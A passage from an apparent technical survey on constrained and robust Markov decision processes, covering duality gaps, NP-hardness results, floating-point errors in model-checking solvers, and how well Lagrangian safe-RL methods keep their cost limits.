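Here ζ divides a permitted failure probability α among the states, and the aim is the highest reward that every state can reach outside its permitted failures. Choosing the split is again a maximisation, so it can be swapped with the maximisation over policies. The remaining minimum over states causes no problem because the action in one state affects only that state's term. Hau and colleagues also correct an earlier version of this program, in which two definitions of a quantile were confused. The difference can matter a great deal, since for a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, one definition puts the 50% quantile at 0 and the other at 1.

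The shortcuts work least well for entropic value at risk, a stricter relative of CVaR. A published risk-level formula overestimates it even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues give a correct formula for evaluating a policy, but it also fails when the program has to optimise the policy.

### Why uncertain models break the duality proof

In a robust CMDP, a policy must meet its cost limits under every transition model in a given set, and the objective is usually the worst-case reward over the same set. The standard assumption is that the set is rectangular, which means the worst-case transition probabilities for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others. Dynamic programming can then find a fixed policy's worst-case reward or cost one state at a time.

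The proof of zero duality gap for ordinary CMDPs averages the occupancy measures of two policies and finds a third policy whose occupancy measure equals that average. This step fails with several models because each policy has a different occupancy measure under each model, and a third policy that matches the average under one model generally does not match it under another. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the set of occupancy measures is no longer convex because the worst model changes with the policy.

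*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) describes the same obstacle in the Lagrangian. When several models are possible, reward may be lowest under one and cost highest under another. The Lagrangian then combines results from two different environments, so maximising it is no longer an ordinary learning problem.

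The linear programs with confidence sets, used for learning an unknown model, avoid this difficulty because they choose the most favourable model in the set. Model and policy then maximise the same objective, so one linear program can find both, whereas a robust CMDP evaluates the policy under the least favourable model.

### A duality gap in two states

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small problem with a positive duality gap. In state *s*₀, the agent can stay (action *a*₀) or try to move to *s*₁ (action *a*₁). The attempt fails with probability *p*, which can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. From *s*₁, the agent always returns to *s*₀ at the next step. Each step in *s*₀ earns a reward of 1, but the agent must spend a minimum discounted time in *s*₁ whatever *p* is.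 This requirement is a cost limit with the sign reversed.

Let γ be 0.5 and let *x* be the probability of choosing *a*₁ in *s*₀. The paper's formulas become

$$
\text{worst-case reward}=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad \text{worst-case time in } s_1=\frac{2x}{8+x}.
$$

Reward is lowest when attempts usually succeed (*p* = 0.25), and the time in *s*₁ is lowest when they usually fail (*p* = 0.75). Ma and colleagues require a time of 1 in *s*₁, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9, so their numerical gap of 21/22 is for a problem with no feasible policy. With a requirement of 1/9, the same formulas do give a positive gap. The dual bound is lowest at a multiplier of 27/11 (about 2.45).

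| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case time in *s*₁ | Lagrangian at 27/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never *a*₁ | 2 | 0 | 1.727 |
| *a*₁ with probability 8/17 | 1.700 | 1/9 | 1.700 |
| Always *a*₁ | 1.455 | 2/9 | 1.727 |
| Fair coin at the start between never and always | 1.727 | 1/9 | 1.727 |

The best stationary policy chooses *a*₁ with probability 8/17 and earns 1.700, while the dual bound is 1.727. The gap is less than 2% of the reward, but it means that the best stationary policy does not maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. On the four-step machine, the right policy at least tied for the maximum. Here, the only stationary policies that maximise the Lagrangian are never choosing *a*₁, which is infeasible, and always choosing it, which earns less reward than the constraint allows.

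A coin toss at the start of each episode eliminates the gap. It does better than the stationary policy because concentrating the attempts in half of the episodes makes the result less sensitive to *p*. The agent has to return to *s*₀ after every visit, so extra attempts bring diminishing returns. With *x* = 8/17, the agent spends 2.7 times as long in *s*₁ under the most favourable *p* as under the least favourable one, compared with 2.45 times as long with *x* = 1.

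The duality gap therefore depends on which policies are allowed. When a mixture draws one of several policies, its worst case is a single model applied to all of them. Its worst-case reward is at least the average of the individual policies' worst-case rewards, and its worst-case cost is at most the average of their worst-case costs. This restores the concave curve in the duality proof, so the gap is zero over all mixtures if some mixture stays strictly within every limit. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof of strong duality that relies on a different policy space, which Ganguly and colleagues describe as an ensemble of the policies learned so far.

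Like other mixtures, the coin toss meets the requirement only on average. In half of all episodes, the agent never tries to reach *s*₁.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, notes that with general sets of models, the best policy may have to depend on the history. If the model stays fixed during an episode, past transitions give the agent evidence about which model it faces, and a stationary policy cannot use that evidence.

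### Conflicting gradients

Even without a duality gap, an algorithm must still maximise the Lagrangian. Policy gradient methods can do this reliably for an ordinary CMDP if every state is a possible starting state, because every stationary point is then a global optimum. Kitamura and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that this property can fail with only two possible models.

The paper frames the problem as minimising costs. In its example, shifting towards the better action lowers the objective cost under that cost's worst model but raises the constraint cost under a different model. The two gradients cancel, so the algorithm stops at a policy that looks locally optimal. The Lagrangian there exceeds its true minimum by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, this gap is about 1.7, and the maximum total cost is 10. The failure can occur even at the optimal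 multiplier.

Their remedy was the epigraph form, which sets a budget for the objective and adjusts it by bisection, using worst-case costs for both the objective and the constraints. For each budget, an inner loop follows the gradient of only the largest violation, where exceeding the budget counts as a violation. The loop therefore never adds gradients from the objective and a constraint.

In the two-state example, the epigraph form finds the policy that no multiplier could produce. With a reward target of 1.70, *x* = 8/17 is the only stationary policy without a violation, because a smaller *x* leaves too little time in *s*₁ and a larger *x* earns too little reward.

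Kitamura and colleagues' paper now carries an erratum stating that its main result is incorrect. That result would have been the first guarantee of a near-optimal policy for robust CMDPs. They claimed that the method reaches an error of ε after a number of worst-case evaluations that grows as 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem assumed that the algorithm can estimate worst-case costs and gradients accurately and that every state is a possible starting state.

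The reformulation is sound, but the proof for the inner loop has an error. Like the CVaR error, it comes from an invalid step involving a minimum and a maximum. When two models tie for the worst case, the algorithm may follow either model's gradient or any blend of the two, and the proof treats the blends like the original gradients. If one gradient is +1 and the other is −1, an equal blend is zero, which looks like an optimum even though the policy could improve under either model alone.

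### How hard robust CMDPs are

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, give a counterexample with three states, two actions, two models and no cost limits. With γ = 0.9, always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. The second policy is a strict local minimum. A small change to it in one state lowers the cost under one model but raises it by more under the other, and small changes in both states also raise the worst-case cost. Finding the better policy takes a large change, and a gradient method that starts at the worse policy stays within a distance of it proportional to the step size. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) had already found such minima in a simple robust problem where a policy's worst-case value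 can be computed in polynomial time.

A better algorithm can't fix this in general. Kitamura and colleagues show in the 2026 paper, by a reduction from 3-SAT (a standard NP-complete problem in logic), that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard even when the set of models is rectangular and finite. Deciding whether any feasible policy exists is also NP-hard. Loosening the tolerance doesn't help much, since for the closely related problem of minimising the largest of several worst-case costs, the proof covers every tolerance below γ²/(2(2 − γ)), which is about 0.37 for γ = 0.9.

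Linear programming solves an ordinary CMDP in polynomial time, and dynamic programming does the same for a rectangular robust problem without cost limits. Combining cost limits with model uncertainty is hard because the rectangular structure doesn't extend to the choice between cost functions. The worst-case model can differ from one limit to the next, so the policy has to meet each limit under that limit's own worst-case model.

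The experiments in the 2024 paper are still evidence about typical problems. On random problems with five limits, the epigraph method quickly found feasible policies with a low objective value, while a Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy in some settings. Averaging the Lagrangian method's action probabilities didn't reliably help. Averaging occupancy measures helped with a single model, but with several models a policy has no single occupancy measure to average.

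### Methods without a dual

Ma and colleagues adapt CRPO, which switches between raising reward and reducing cost, into rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO). RRPO evaluates everything under the worst-case model and treats the best reward found so far as an extra constraint. If the policy violates a safety constraint, RRPO takes a step to reduce the violation. If the reward has dropped below the best value so far, it takes a step to recover it. Otherwise, it stores the policy and raises the reward target. In the published pseudocode, the policy doesn't change in this last case, so the next round would repeat the same result. A working version presumably also takes a step to increase reward in this case.

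The theorem bounds both the shortfall in reward and the violation after *T* updates by a term of order 1/√*T* plus a term proportional to *c*. Only the first term shrinks with training. The number *c* is the largest distance between the next-state probabilities of any two models in the set, and is 0.5 in the two-state example. The proof also assumes that the worst-case evaluations are accurate and that every policy visits every state with at least some fixed probability under its worst-case model.

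The original submission had no such error term. Ma and colleagues added it to repair the proof after a discussion during peer review showed that a bound failed for negative advantages. The term weakens the result considerably. Ma and colleagues concede that CRPO trained on a single nominal model, ignoring uncertainty, should have an error of the same order. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the robust algorithm.

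The evidence for RRPO comes from experiments instead. On a grid where moves always succeed in training but the agent sometimes slips in testing, RRPO learned a longer, safer route to the target, while CRPO took the shortest path, which risks violating the limit when the agent slips. One advantage of the error term is that it makes the theorem consistent with the hardness result, since the theorem guarantees little when the models differ a lot.

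Ganguly and colleagues divide the objective cost by a large constant, so that it matters only when the policy meets every limit with a margin ξ, and then reduce whichever term is largest. This removes the bisection. They make the stronger claim that their method finds a strictly feasible policy within ε of the optimum after on the order of 1/(ξε)² updates. In four test problems with γ = 0.9, it took between a quarter and about half of the epigraph method's running time.

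This bound assumes that the optimal policy stays below every limit by ξ, which is much stronger than the usual assumption that some policy does. Neither the four-step machine nor the two-state example satisfies it, because the best policy in each exactly meets the limit. When safety limits reduce the achievable reward, the optimal policy tends to lie on a limit, so the assumption excludes many important cases.

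Their second bound does not require a known margin. It grows as 1/ε⁴ and allows violations of up to ε. The bound is hard to reconcile with the 2026 hardness result, which covers approximate solutions of the same kind of problem. Their analysis requires only a way to compute each policy's worst-case costs, which is available for the hard problems. Unless P = NP, the bound must fail on some of these problems or have constants that grow faster than any polynomial. The measured speed-ups don't depend on the theorem, but they don't provide the guarantee that it would.

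### Where the structure survives

Uncertainty about costs causes much less trouble for convex methods than uncertainty about transitions. If the transition model is known, each policy still has one occupancy measure, and the worst-case cost over a set of cost functions is a maximum of linear functions of that measure, which is convex. A convex program therefore still works if the designer is unsure how much damage a collision causes, but generally not if the designer is unsure how often the brakes fail.

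For gradient methods, Kitamura and colleagues identify two conditions under which every stationary point is globally optimal, provided every state can be the starting state. The first is that each policy has only one worst-case transition model. The second is that, when several models tie for the worst case, one of them assigns every action at least as high a future cost as the others. An action that looks better under that model is then better under all of them, so their gradients cannot conflict.

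Rectangular problems with a single cost function meet the second condition. A designer can enforce the first by penalising models far from a nominal one, which makes the worst case unique but changes the problem. Under either condition, the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁴, with a factor of 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸. For γ = 0.9 that factor alone is 10¹⁸, so the method may be impractical even though the theorem guarantees that it eventually works.

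Checking a given policy remains much easier than finding the best one. Dynamic programming computes the worst-case cost of a fixed policy over a rectangular set in polynomial time, and the risk-level formula gives the exact CVaR of a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level. A designer can therefore train a policy with any of these methods, including those whose proofs have failed, and certify the result separately if the problem is small enough. A failed check rules out only that policy. In a robust CMDP, deciding whether any feasible policy exists is NP-hard.

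## Do exact solvers return correct answers in floating-point arithmetic?

In theory, linear programming and policy iteration both solve a small decision problem exactly. Policy iteration evaluates a policy, switches to better actions and repeats until nothing improves. In practice, most solvers use floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits and accept answers that satisfy the constraints only approximately. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, tested how often the answers are wrong. They ran ten linear-programming solvers, policy iteration and value iteration through Storm and mcsta, two model checkers (programs that check a model of a system against a specification).

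The study measures safety as verification tools usually do, by the highest probability, over all policies, that the system ever reaches a bad state. This formulation has no discounting, no fixed number of steps and no separate cost limit. Its linear program has one unknown per state, like the dual program for CMDPs, but no multipliers.

### A process that keeps starting again

Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of small test problems on which every floating-point method they tried failed. From a start state, the process moves with equal probability onto one of two chains of length *n*, one ending in failure and the other in a safe finish. In each chain state, the policy can step or jump. A step moves one state forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start. A jump goes directly to failure or to the safe finish, each with probability 1/2.

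Jumping at the first opportunity gives a failure probability of 1/2. The policy most likely to fail always steps on the failure chain, so it either fails or starts again. On the safe chain, it steps until the last state before the end and then jumps. Each attempt from the start fails with probability 2/2ⁿ and finishes safely with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the process eventually fails with probability 2/3. By symmetry, the lowest possible failure probability is 1/3.

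For *n* = 20, simple value iteration returns a minimum probability of 0.247 and a maximum of 0.500. The table shows the largest *n* for which each of the other methods computes both probabilities to within 0.01 at its default settings.

| Method | Largest *n* with correct answers |
|---|---|
| COPT, CPLEX, Gurobi | 18 |
| Policy iteration in Storm | 20 |
| HiGHS, Mosek | 22 |
| GLPK | 24 |
| Glop | 25 |
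| lp_solve | 28 |
| SoPlex in floating point | 34 |

For larger *n*, the methods incorrectly return about 0.5 as the solution for both the minimum and maximum probabilities. (Glop and GLPK get the maximum wrong first, and get the minimum wrong only from *n* = 29 and *n* = 52, respectively.) A designer who accepts a failure probability of up to 0.6 would therefore approve a system that can fail with probability 0.67.

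### How a tiny violation becomes a large error

The linear program looks for the smallest values *x*(*s*) that satisfy

$$x(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s')\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

with *x* fixed at 1 for failure and 0 for the safe finish. A solver accepts values that miss these conditions by no more than a feasibility tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in Gurobi and 10⁻⁷ in HiGHS.

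Suppose the solver gives the start state the value 1/2 and works out all other values correctly from that. Every state on the safe chain then has value 1/2. The first state on the failure chain has value 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ, because a run from there reaches failure with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ and otherwise returns to the start. The start state should have the average of the two chains' first values, which is 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Its value is therefore too low by 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and all the other conditions hold exactly.

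Hartmanns and colleagues varied the tolerances of Gurobi and HiGHS and found that both solvers failed at the same *n*. This calculation predicts all of those results.

| Tolerance | Largest *n* with correct answers | Shortfall at that *n* | Shortfall at the next *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 12 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 18 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
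| 10⁻⁷ | 22 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 25 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 28 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The small shortfall matters because the process passes through the start state many times. Under the worst policy, each attempt ends in failure or a safe finish with probability 3/2ⁿ, so the process makes 2ⁿ/3 attempts on average, or about 350,000 for *n* = 20. Multiplying the shortfall by the number of attempts gives 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ × 2ⁿ/3 = 1/6, which is the difference between 2/3 and 1/2. A tighter tolerance only moves the wrong answer to a larger *n*, so no tolerance is safe for every model. Gurobi also does not accept tolerances below 10⁻⁹.

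### Policy iteration with an approximate evaluator

Policy iteration has no feasibility tolerance, but it has to evaluate each policy, and many evaluation methods are only accurate to within some ε. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that the final error can be much larger than ε. In their example, the goal is to maximise the probability of reaching a target. Action *a* leads to a state that reaches the target with probability 0.1 and otherwise fails. Action *b* leads to a state that reaches the target with probability δ/2, fails with probability δ/2 and otherwise returns to the state where the action is chosen. Always choosing *b* reaches the target with probability 0.5.

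Suppose δ is 0.002, ε is 0.001, and the algorithm starts with the policy that chooses *a*. Trying *b* once and then going back to *a* succeeds with probability 0.1008. An evaluator with an error of 0.001 may return 0.101 for *a*, so *b* looks worse and the algorithm stops. The final policy succeeds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, an error of 400 times ε.

The algorithm avoids this if it evaluates every policy exactly. It can also avoid this by computing lower and upper bounds on each action's value and choosing an action only when its lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others.

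### When value iteration should stop

Value iteration starts with a value of 0 for every state except the target. It then repeatedly replaces each value with the average value of the next states under the best action. The values rise towards the true probabilities but generally never reach them, so the program usually stops when an update changes no value by more than ε, often 10⁻⁶.

A small change between updates does not imply a small error in the estimate. Suppose that in each hour a machine fails with probability 3 × 10⁻⁷, retires safely with probability 10⁻⁷ and otherwise carries on. It eventually fails with probability 0.75. The first update raises the estimate from 0 to 3 × 10⁻⁷. This change is below the stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the program stops and reports a failure probability of almost zero. If the threshold applied to the relative change instead, the program would stop at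 an estimate of about 0.21.

*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small example whose true answer is 0.75. The model checkers Storm and PRISM both returned 0.7248 with ε = 10⁻⁶ and 0.7497 with ε = 10⁻⁸. Nothing in the output shows how far off either number is.

Interval iteration adds a second set of values that starts at 1 and falls. The true probability always lies between the two sets, so the program can stop when they are close enough. This takes about 33 million updates for the machine that fails or retires, and took about 300,000 in Quatmann and Katoen's example. If a policy can circle between two states forever, each state's upper value of 1 keeps the other's at 1, so the program has to merge the states in such loops before it starts.

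Sound value iteration, Quatmann and Katoen's own method, often needs far fewer updates. For each state it tracks the probability *p<sub>k</sub>*(*s*) of reaching the target within *k* steps and the probability *q<sub>k</sub>*(*s*) that the outcome is still open after *k* steps. If *P*\* is the highest true probability among the open states and *s*\* is the state that has it, then *P*\* ≤ *p<sub>k</sub>*(*s*\*) + *q<sub>k</sub>*(*s*\*)*P*\*, and rearranging gives

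$$P^*\;\le\;\max_s\frac{p_k(s)}{1-q_k(s)}.$$

The smallest value of the same ratio is a lower bound. For the machine, the ratio is already 0.75 after one update (3 × 10⁻⁷ divided by 4 × 10⁻⁷). Models with many states need more updates because the ratio differs between states. Models with several actions also need a check that the upper bound stays valid when the best action changes. On 130 benchmark problems, the method was on average about 20% faster than interval iteration.

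Optimistic value iteration (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) first runs ordinary value iteration, then tries to prove that the result is accurate. It adds a small amount to each value and applies one more update. If no value rises, the increased values are proven upper bounds. Otherwise, it continues from the lower values with a stricter stopping rule and tries again. In most of the paper's tests, this took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration. It could in principle run forever, but it finished on all 94 test problems.

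These methods solve the stopping problem but can still be slow. On the two-chain family, they return correct answers, but their running time becomes excessive as *n* grows.

### Rounding errors and verified software

The proofs for all three methods assume exact arithmetic. Hartmanns (2021) shows in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* that rounding can still make them return wrong answers. In his example, the true probability is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸ and the specification allows at most 1/2. Floating-point arithmetic could not distinguish the two values, so Storm and mcsta reported that the system met the specification, even when he selected a sound algorithm.

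His remedy is to round every calculation for the lower values down and every calculation for the upper values up, which processors can do on request. The true probability then stays between the two despite rounding. If the interval stops shrinking before it reaches the requested width, the program returns the wider interval. In the example, it correctly returns "unknown".

Switching the rounding direction for every state roughly doubled the running time on a recent Intel laptop. AVX-512 instructions, which specify the rounding direction as part of each calculation, almost eliminated the slowdown. On processors without them, the program can update all the lower values before all the upper ones, so it switches direction only twice per iteration.

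A correct algorithm can still be implemented incorrectly. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that their low-level code for interval iteration, including its directed rounding, always returns valid lower and upper bounds. On 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states, the verified code was about as fast as the unverified versions. It used 20% more memory on average than the standard unverified version, which Kohlen and colleagues attribute to memory management in the surrounding program.

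The proof does not guarantee that the floating-point bounds will meet, though they came within 10⁻⁶ of each other on every benchmark. It applies to probabilities of reaching a state but not to expected costs. It also does not cover the code that reads the model, merges loops and converts the probabilities to floating-point numbers.

One can verify a program that checks the solver's answers instead of verifying the solver itself. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, do this for probabilities and expected rewards. To certify an upper bound, their checker applies one update to the values and confirms that none of them rises. Lower bounds also need a proof that the process cannot avoid the target forever in the relevant states. The same kind of check makes the dual solution of a linear program convincing, but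 the checker must have no numerical tolerance. For the two-chain problem with *n* = 19, Gurobi's value of 0.5 for the start state passes Gurobi's own test, but an exact check rejects it because the condition requires about 0.50000095.

Solvers can also avoid rounding by storing every number as a fraction, but the fractions get longer as the calculation proceeds, which takes time and memory. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (Giro, 2012) reduces this overhead by starting the simplex method from a corner of the linear program that corresponds to a policy. In the paper's experiments, exact arithmetic then added little to the total running time.

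### Errors on ordinary benchmarks

The two-chain family is artificial, so results on it are weak evidence of how often solvers fail in normal use. Hartmanns and colleagues also tested the methods on 80 more typical problems, including network protocols and grid worlds, with a time limit of 15 minutes each. They counted an answer as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1%. Nine of the problems had no reference answer, so the test could have missed errors on those.

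| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple value iteration, Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Simple value iteration, mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Gurobi, through Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| COPT | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| HiGHS | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Mosek | 32 | 0 | 48 |
| CPLEX | 28 | 1 | 51 |
| SoPlex, floating point | 11 | 1 | 68 |
| SoPlex, exact | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Z3, exact | 1 | 0 | 79 |

Wrong answers from linear-programming solvers were rare. Running out of time or memory was a much bigger problem, even though linear programming has the better worst-case running time in theory. In a separate run, tightening Gurobi's tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ removed its one wrong answer and raised the total time only from 220 to 225 minutes. Loosening it to 10⁻³ produced nine wrong answers. A tighter tolerance did not always reduce errors for HiGHS, which gave two wrong answers at 10⁻⁷ and none at 10⁻⁶.

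In Storm, interval iteration, optimistic value iteration and sound value iteration gave no wrong answers, and the first two each solved 77 of the 80 problems. In mcsta, interval iteration gave 12 wrong answers, optimistic value iteration gave 2 and sound value iteration gave 13. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute at least some of these errors to bugs in the code that merges loops, which supports the case for verified software.

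Among the exact methods, a version of value iteration that searches for the nearest suitable fraction solved only 25 problems. Policy iteration with exact evaluation solved 27, or 50 when it split the model into parts and solved them one at a time. It solved more problems than policy iteration with some floating-point evaluators, possibly because rounding errors made the floating-point versions switch policies unnecessarily.

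The structure of the two-chain family occurs in practice. Another 200 test problems came from an application that monitors a running system and estimates its risk. The models in these problems often return to the initial state, and value iteration gave wrong answers on many of them. Policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better.

### What changes with discounting or a fixed horizon

The discount factor or fixed horizon of a CMDP limits how much small errors can add up. If the values in a solver's dual solution violate the dual constraints by at most τ, a small increase in the values can correct them. With discounting, adding τ/(1 − γ) to every value is enough, because the left side of each constraint rises by that amount and the right side by only γ times as much. With a fixed horizon, adding τ for each remaining step is enough. For τ = 10⁻⁶, the corrected bound on the reward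 is looser by at most 0.0001 when γ is 0.99, and by at most 0.00005 over 50 steps. Without discounting or a fixed horizon, adding a constant does not correct the violations because it raises both sides equally.

But discounting also changes the quantity being computed. The two-chain process with *n* = 20 runs for about a million steps on average under its worst policy. With γ = 0.99, failures that late have almost no weight, so the discounted result gives almost no information about whether the system eventually fails. To give failures after a million steps substantial weight, 1 − γ would have to be about 10⁻⁶. The correction would then be about 1, which is too large for a useful bound on a probability.

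A tolerance can also be too large for the safety limit. If a program limits the probability of failure to 10⁻⁷, a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ may accept a policy whose probability of failure is eleven times the limit. Multiplying both sides of the constraint by 10⁷, so that the limit becomes 1, avoids this.

Value iteration alone cannot replace the linear program when there are separate cost limits, because the best policy may have to randomise. But once the policy is fixed, there are no choices left to optimise, and interval iteration, a form of value iteration, can check the result. With directed rounding, it can bound the policy's probability of failure without relying on the solver that found the policy.

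## Do neural-network policies meet their cost limits?

Interval iteration can certify a policy only if the model is complete and small enough to store. To test a neural-network policy, researchers usually run it in a simulator and average the costs of the sampled episodes. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) did this for 2,480 training runs in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks with costs. In four of the tasks, a small robot has to avoid certain objects or areas as it moves around a plane. In the other four, a robot with legs has to run or hop forward without exceeding a speed limit.

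They trained every policy with PPO-Lagrangian or a close variant and set the Lagrange multiplier in three ways. The first was to keep it fixed. They tried 25 values between 0.1 and 10 and picked the one that best matched each cost limit. The second was the gradient update of dual descent. The third was PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, a standard technique for regulating machines. Its update is

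$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\Delta_k\big),$$

where *e<sub>k</sub>* is the current cost minus the limit, *I<sub>k</sub>* is the running total of these differences (never below zero), and Δ<sub>k</sub> is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The integral term alone is essentially dual descent. The proportional term responds to the current violation without waiting for a total to build up. The derivative term can respond before there is any violation. If the cost rises from 15 to 22 under a limit of 25, dual descent lowers the multiplier, while a large enough *K<sub>D</sub>* raises it.

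The table gives the results for PointGoal1, in which the robot must reach a series of goals among hazards. Each number is an average over ten training runs that differ only in their random seeds.

| Cost limit | Measure | Best fixed multiplier | Gradient updates | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | cost | 8.49 | 9.06 | 27.47 |
| 10 | reward | 5.80 | 6.62 | 22.34 |
| 25 | cost | 25.48 | 25.52 | 30.84 |
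| 25 | reward | 23.80 | 22.83 | 24.73 |

PID control earned the most reward at a cost limit of 10 only because it exceeded the limit. Its gains were probably too low to enforce it. Spoor and colleagues set *K<sub>P</sub>* and *K<sub>I</sub>* to 0.0001 and *K<sub>D</sub>* to zero, which removed the derivative term. The best fixed multiplier for this limit was 4.67, and the learned one started at 1. If the learned multiplier changed once per batch of 20,000 steps, it had 1,750 updates, and reaching 4.67 would have required the cost to exceed the limit by about 21 on average throughout training. The cost was still 17 above the limit at the end, so the multiplier was still rising when training stopped. Spoor and colleagues note that they tested only this setting of the gains.

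No method was best in every case. Gradient updates kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases (eight tasks with two limits each), while PID control and the fixed multiplier each did so in nine. Among methods that met the limit, gradient updates earned the most reward in seven cases, PID control in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining case, PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit.

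The fixed multiplier did badly even though it was set to the optimal value in advance. On the four-legged Ant with a cost limit of 25, it produced an average cost of 0.52 and an average reward of −2,602, while updating the multiplier by gradient steps produced a reward of 3,387 at a cost of 27.75. Duality theory gives some reason to expect this, since even the optimal multiplier may not single out a good policy. But the experiment doesn't test that theory cleanly, because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient at each update to match the length of the reward gradient, so the weight on each unit of cost could change even when the multiplier was fixed.

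### What the averages hide

The average cost over seeds can be within the limit even when some of the trained policies exceed it. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, PID control had an average cost of 16.76 with a standard deviation of 28.28. Ten costs between 0 and 25 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 12.4. If the reported figure measures variation between seeds, at least one run must have exceeded the limit, probably by a lot. Someone who trains only one policy could therefore get one that exceeds the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need for this reason.

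Each run's cost is also an average over the last 5% of training, or 1.75 million steps, so it leaves out any costs from the first 33 million. The policy changes about 87 times during those last steps, and cautious policies can offset dangerous ones in the average. Gradient updates make this likely, because they push the average cost over time towards the limit even when the policy's cost swings above and below it. On PointGoal1, the average cost of 25.52 had a standard deviation of 0.56, but either ten steady runs or ten that oscillated in the same way could produce such a small spread.

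A training run can end with an average cost within the limit even if the cost often exceeded the limit during training. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a final average cost of 22.46 for PPO-Lagrangian on Ant, where the limit is 25. In the paper's logs of complete training runs, the cost was above the limit in 38.7% of updates.

### Comparisons between methods

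OmniSafe, the software library that Spoor and colleagues used, publishes results for many algorithms trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. The table shows how many tasks had an average cost within the limit, based on the figures in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*.

| Method | How it handles cost | Speed-limit tasks (of 6) | Navigation tasks (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | trust region | 6 | 0 |
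| P3O | fixed penalty on violations | 4 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | gradient-updated multiplier | 5 | 3 |
| PPO with PID control | PID-updated multiplier | 6 | 2 |
| PPO with Saute | remaining budget in the state | 6 | 6 |
| PPO with early termination | ends the episode at the limit | 6 | 8 |

Whether a policy meets its cost limit depends more on the type of task than on whether the method is primal or primal-dual. Nearly every method meets the limit on the speed-limit tasks, but both CPO and the multiplier methods mostly fail on the navigation tasks. The methods in the last two rows are less successful than their costs suggest. Saute met the limit on PointButton1, a button-pressing task, with a reward of −1.47, compared with 27.03 for PPO without constraints, so it had learned to stay safe but not to press buttons. Early termination had an average cost of exactly 25.00, with no variation, on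 five navigation tasks because the stopping rule ended the episodes, so this result doesn't show what the policy would do if it weren't stopped. Relying on the stopping rule may be good enough in a factory with an emergency stop, but a car on a motorway can't just end the episode.

Training settings can matter as much as the algorithm. On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian gets a reward of 12.96 in OmniSafe's table and 22.83 in Spoor and colleagues' experiments, which trained for 3.5 times as long and rescaled the gradients. Its cost is about 25.5 in both studies.

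OmniSafe's *Case Study* also examines costs during training. Costs fluctuated widely under PPO-Lagrangian, and PID control greatly reduced the most extreme violations. However, the plots omit data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they could hide rare but severe violations, such as a robot's one catastrophic episode in a thousand.

Two comparisons from 2026 favour methods that start penalising cost before the policy reaches the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a modified log barrier to a trust-region method. Near and beyond the limit, the barrier continues as a straight line with slope τ. An unsafe policy therefore still gets a useful gradient, but the implied multiplier cannot exceed τ. On the four-step machine, the policy would always go fast for any τ below 0.8.

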